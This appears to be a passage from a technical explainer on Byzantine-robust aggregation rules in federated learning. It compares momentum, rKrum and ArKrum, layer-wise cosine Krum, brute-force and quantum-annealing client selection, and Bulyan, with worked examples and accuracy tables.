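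How much the model gains from momentum depends on how often Krum switches clients. One client's successive averages share most of the same past gradients, so their errors are similar and add up over several rounds. If Krum always chose the same client, momentum would leave the noise accumulated over many small steps almost unchanged. The model would get the full reduction to 5 per cent if Krum chose a different client each round, because the errors would then be nearly independent. Since a client whose update is central in one round is likely to be central in the next, the actual gain is probably somewhere in between.

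Momentum improves protection more directly. It averages each client's gradients over successive steps, which reduces noise and shrinks the spread of the honest updates. Krum's possible error scales with that spread, so a smaller spread makes harmful updates harder to disguise as honest ones. But a client with unusual data averages gradients that all reflect those data, so its updates still differ from those of other clients. Reducing noise may even make Krum favour the larger group of similar clients more consistently, as larger batches do.

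All the MNIST experiments above used momentum with β = 0.9, so they do not isolate its effect on accuracy. But momentum alone is not enough on very uneven data, because Krum's accuracy still fell to about 10 per cent under two attacks.

Each client has to store a vector as long as the model between rounds. This is easy for a hospital that takes part in every round, but a phone that takes part once has no past gradients to average. The average also lags behind the model because it includes gradients computed at the weights of earlier rounds. With β = 0.9, the gradients are nine rounds old on average.

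### Estimating f from the updates

A server that assumes too many attackers makes Multi-Krum and mixing average fewer updates than they could. rKrum estimates the number afresh in every round. *Secure and Private Federated Learning* describes it and introduces an extension called ArKrum. For each client, rKrum sorts the squared distances to the other updates and looks for a break between short and long ones:

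1. It tries each place where the list could be cut in two.
2. For each cut, it adds up the squared differences between the distances and the mean of their own part.
3. It keeps the cut with the smallest total and treats the distances after it as a sign of Byzantine clients.

In the example with two attackers at −4, the squared distances from the honest update 1.0 are 0.01, 0.04, 0.16, 0.25, 25 and 25. The best cut comes after 0.25, which gives the correct estimate of two attackers. But if one attacker moves to −400, the last distance becomes 160,801 and the best cut comes after 25. The estimate then drops to one, so an extreme update can keep a less extreme attacker from being counted.

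ArKrum tries to prevent this by removing extreme distances before it looks for the break. Its printed algorithm drops every distance above twice the median minus the smallest distance. The paper's text gives a different threshold, which works out to the median itself and would discard nearly half the list, so implementers have to choose between them. ArKrum then finds the client whose update has the lowest score and returns the mean of the n − f̂ updates nearest to that update, where f̂ is that client's estimate of f. This averaging reduces noise, whereas estimating f alone would not, because Krum would still return a single client's update.

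A list of distances can also have a break when every client is honest. In the example with seven honest clients, the squared distances from 1.2 are 0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.09, 0.36 and 0.49. The best cut comes after 0.09, so the clients with updates 0.5 and 0.6 look like attackers. The server will exclude honest clients with unusual data unless it also tests whether the break is meaningful.

The estimate also needs an upper limit. An attacker at −4 is at distance zero from the other attacker and far from all five honest clients, so the best cut in its distances gives an estimate of five Byzantine clients. Krum would then count 7 − 5 − 2 = 0 neighbours, and the attacker's score would be zero. Capping the estimate below half the clients, at 2 in this example, prevents this.

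If attackers imitate the honest clients' spread, there may be no gap between the two groups. Underestimating the number of attackers then lets more of their updates into the average, while overestimating it excludes honest clients at the edge. Knowing the correct number is still not enough to identify which clients are attackers.

*Secure and Private Federated Learning* illustrates this with experiments on 100 clients, 48 of them Byzantine, in which Krum and Multi-Krum received the correct number of Byzantine clients, f. Against attacks that used random vectors or added noise, ArKrum performed about as well as Multi-Krum on MNIST and on a set of tweets labelled by sentiment. When attackers trained on wrong labels, all the Krum variants failed, including those that knew f. Plain averaging still worked on MNIST under that attack with non-IID data.

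These tests do not show whether estimating f recovers accuracy. They used 48 attackers among 100 clients, the most Krum can tolerate, so a server that always assumed the maximum would have been right. Estimating f could recover accuracy when there are few or no attackers, but the tests do not include such a case. The results also appear only as curves, without accuracy figures.

### Comparing directions, layer by layer

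García-Márquez and colleagues changed what Krum compares. In one of their networks, the first convolutional layer has about 600 weights and the first dense layer has 1.6 million. The dense layer therefore contributes most of the distance between two updates and largely decides which one Krum chooses for the whole model. Their version works as follows:

1. The server shortens any update that is longer than the median length.
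2. It splits the updates by layer.
3. Within each layer, it runs Krum with the cosine distance, 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between two vectors.
4. It joins the winning layers, which may come from different clients, into one update.

Cosine distance ignores length, so it can rank neighbours differently from ordinary distance only when vectors differ in length. The updates still differ in length after the first step, which shortens long updates but does not lengthen short ones. Using cosine distance could therefore weaken Krum's preference for short updates, which earlier made it favour the client whose data the model already fitted best.

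The table gives main-task accuracy in per cent over the last ten rounds, without attackers. The cosine results include the shortening step.

| Dataset | Krum | By layer | Cosine | By layer with cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | 84.4 | 86.5 | 83.6 | 87.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.2 | 87.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| EMNIST, IID | 98.4 | 98.7 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| EMNIST, one writer per client | 89.9 | 92.3 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
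| CelebA, IID | 91.3 | 92.0 | 91.2 | 91.7 |
| CelebA, one celebrity per client | 72.4 | 71.2 | 87.0 | 88.5 |

The combination beat Krum on all six tasks. Its largest gain was 16 points, when each client held one celebrity's photographs. Nearly all of that gain came from cosine distance and shortening, whose effects the experiment does not separate. The gains on IID data were at most 2.7 points, which makes sense because each layer still comes from a single client and keeps that client's noise.

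Averaging can add to the gain. Using cosine distance and shortening with Multi-Krum at m = 5 raised accuracy from 82.8 to 94.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 81.0 to 90.1 per cent on the non-IID version of CelebA. Choosing updates separately for each layer made little further difference.

García-Márquez and colleagues argue that working layer by layer also gives a better theoretical guarantee, because Krum's condition is easier to meet with fewer weights. But a layer's gradient is also shorter than the whole model's, so a layer with a very short gradient can fail the condition even when the whole model meets it.

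Choosing by layer also gives an attacker several chances to have an update chosen, because an update that looks unusual as a whole may still be central in one layer. The shortening step is essential because cosine distance depends only on an update's direction, not its length. In the larger network, very long updates to some layers could make the model useless.

### Choosing a group together

Multi-Krum scores each client separately, so the clients it selects may not form the tightest possible group. El Mhamdi and colleagues tested a rule called Brute, which instead compares whole groups of n − f updates and averages the tightest one. Krum's designers had rejected as too slow a majority-based rule that uses the same search.

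Brute kept its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the attack that lowered Krum's accuracy by 33 per cent. The comparison is uneven, because Brute ran with 11 clients and batches of 256 images, while Krum ran with 39 clients and batches of 128. When the researchers raised the initial learning rate to 0.5, Brute failed as well. With 57 clients and f = 27, Brute would take more than five months to complete a single round, even if it checked a billion groups per second.

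Ferenczi, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via QUBO-Based Client Selection on Quantum Annealers*, looked for a faster way to search the possible groups of clients. They give each client a variable that is 1 if the server selects it and 0 otherwise, then minimize the total distance plus a penalty for selecting the wrong number of clients. A quantum annealer, a machine built for such problems, can then search for a group with a low total without checking every group.

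In the main experiments, the server selected 12 of 15 clients, and a program simulated the annealing on an ordinary computer. There are only 455 possible groups of 12, so the program could have checked them all. The table shows the percentage of clients that each method classified correctly on MNIST.

| Attack | Multi-Krum | Joint selection |
|---|---|---|
| Large shifts in a fifth of the weights | 81.3 | 95.1 |
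| Large shifts in 5 per cent of the weights | 66.7 | 80.9 |
| Random noise | 100 | 60 |
| Wrong labels | 100 | 60 |

Joint selection did better on four of 13 attacks and worse on the other nine. A score of 60 per cent here means it accepted all three attackers and rejected three honest clients.

The printed cost function may explain the failure against random noise. It is supposed to minimize the distances among the selected clients, but the terms for those distances cancel. This leaves the total distance between selected and rejected clients, so the function penalizes rejecting an outlier. In the seven-client example, using ordinary distance, rejecting both attackers at −4 gives a total of 50, while rejecting the honest 0.5 and 1.0 gives only 21.7. The joint method also used cosine distance while Multi-Krum used ordinary distance, so the results provide little evidence about joint selection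 itself.

Ferenczi and colleagues later combined the two methods and added a penalty for selecting clients whose updates are suspiciously similar. They tested the combination with 100 clients, 20 of them Byzantine. Under the attack on 5 per cent of the weights, it classified 95.2 per cent of clients correctly, compared with 72.0 per cent for Multi-Krum. These are detection rates over only five rounds, and the study does not report main-task accuracy.

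Even a perfect search for the tightest group would do little for honest clients with unusual data. In the two-camp example, the tightest group of eight contains all six 0s and two 1s. Its mean is 0.25, the same as Multi-Krum's.

### Bulyan's second filter

Bulyan adds a check on each weight, so that an attacker cannot hide a large error in one of them. It has two stages:

1. The server runs Krum, sets the winner aside and repeats this until it has n − 2f updates.
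2. For each weight separately, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values closest to it.

With 100 clients and f = 10, the first stage selects 80 updates and the second averages 60 values for each weight. If a selected update contains one enormous value, the second stage drops that value and can still use the rest of the update. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that each resulting weight differs from an honest client's value by no more than about the ordinary noise in that value.

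The second stage matters because the first can let attackers through. By the first stage's last run, only 2f + 1 updates remain, fewer than the 2f + 3 that Krum's guarantee requires. But at most f of the selected updates are Byzantine, and n ≥ 4f + 3 ensures that at least 2f + 3 updates are selected. The median of each weight therefore always lies between honest values.

This requirement roughly halves the number of attackers the server can tolerate. With 100 clients, Bulyan can tolerate 24 attackers and Krum 48, and with ten clients, Bulyan can tolerate one and Krum three. Bulyan's running time is still O(n²d), because the server can reuse the distances between updates in every run.

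Bulyan also reduces noise. With normally distributed noise, 100 clients and f = 10, the variance is a little over 1 per cent of one client's, close to what averaging achieves. The variance is higher when f is near the maximum Bulyan can tolerate. With 39 clients and f = 9, the second stage averages only three values per weight, which leaves roughly 7 per cent of one client's noise variance, compared with 2.6 per cent for the mean of all 39.

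El Mhamdi and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy in that setting without attackers. Bulyan's accuracy came close to that of averaging once batches reached 24 images on MNIST and 36 on CIFAR-10. They compared the rules after 250 and 350 rounds, when noise may not yet limit accuracy, and did not include Krum.

Bulyan can still ignore clients whose data are rare. In the earlier example, 90 clients send 0 and ten send 1, so the mean is 0.1. If the server assumes ten attackers (f = 10), Krum, Bulyan and mixing before Krum all return 0. If it assumes only one, mixing before Krum gives 0.09 and Bulyan about 0.07, while Krum alone still returns 0.
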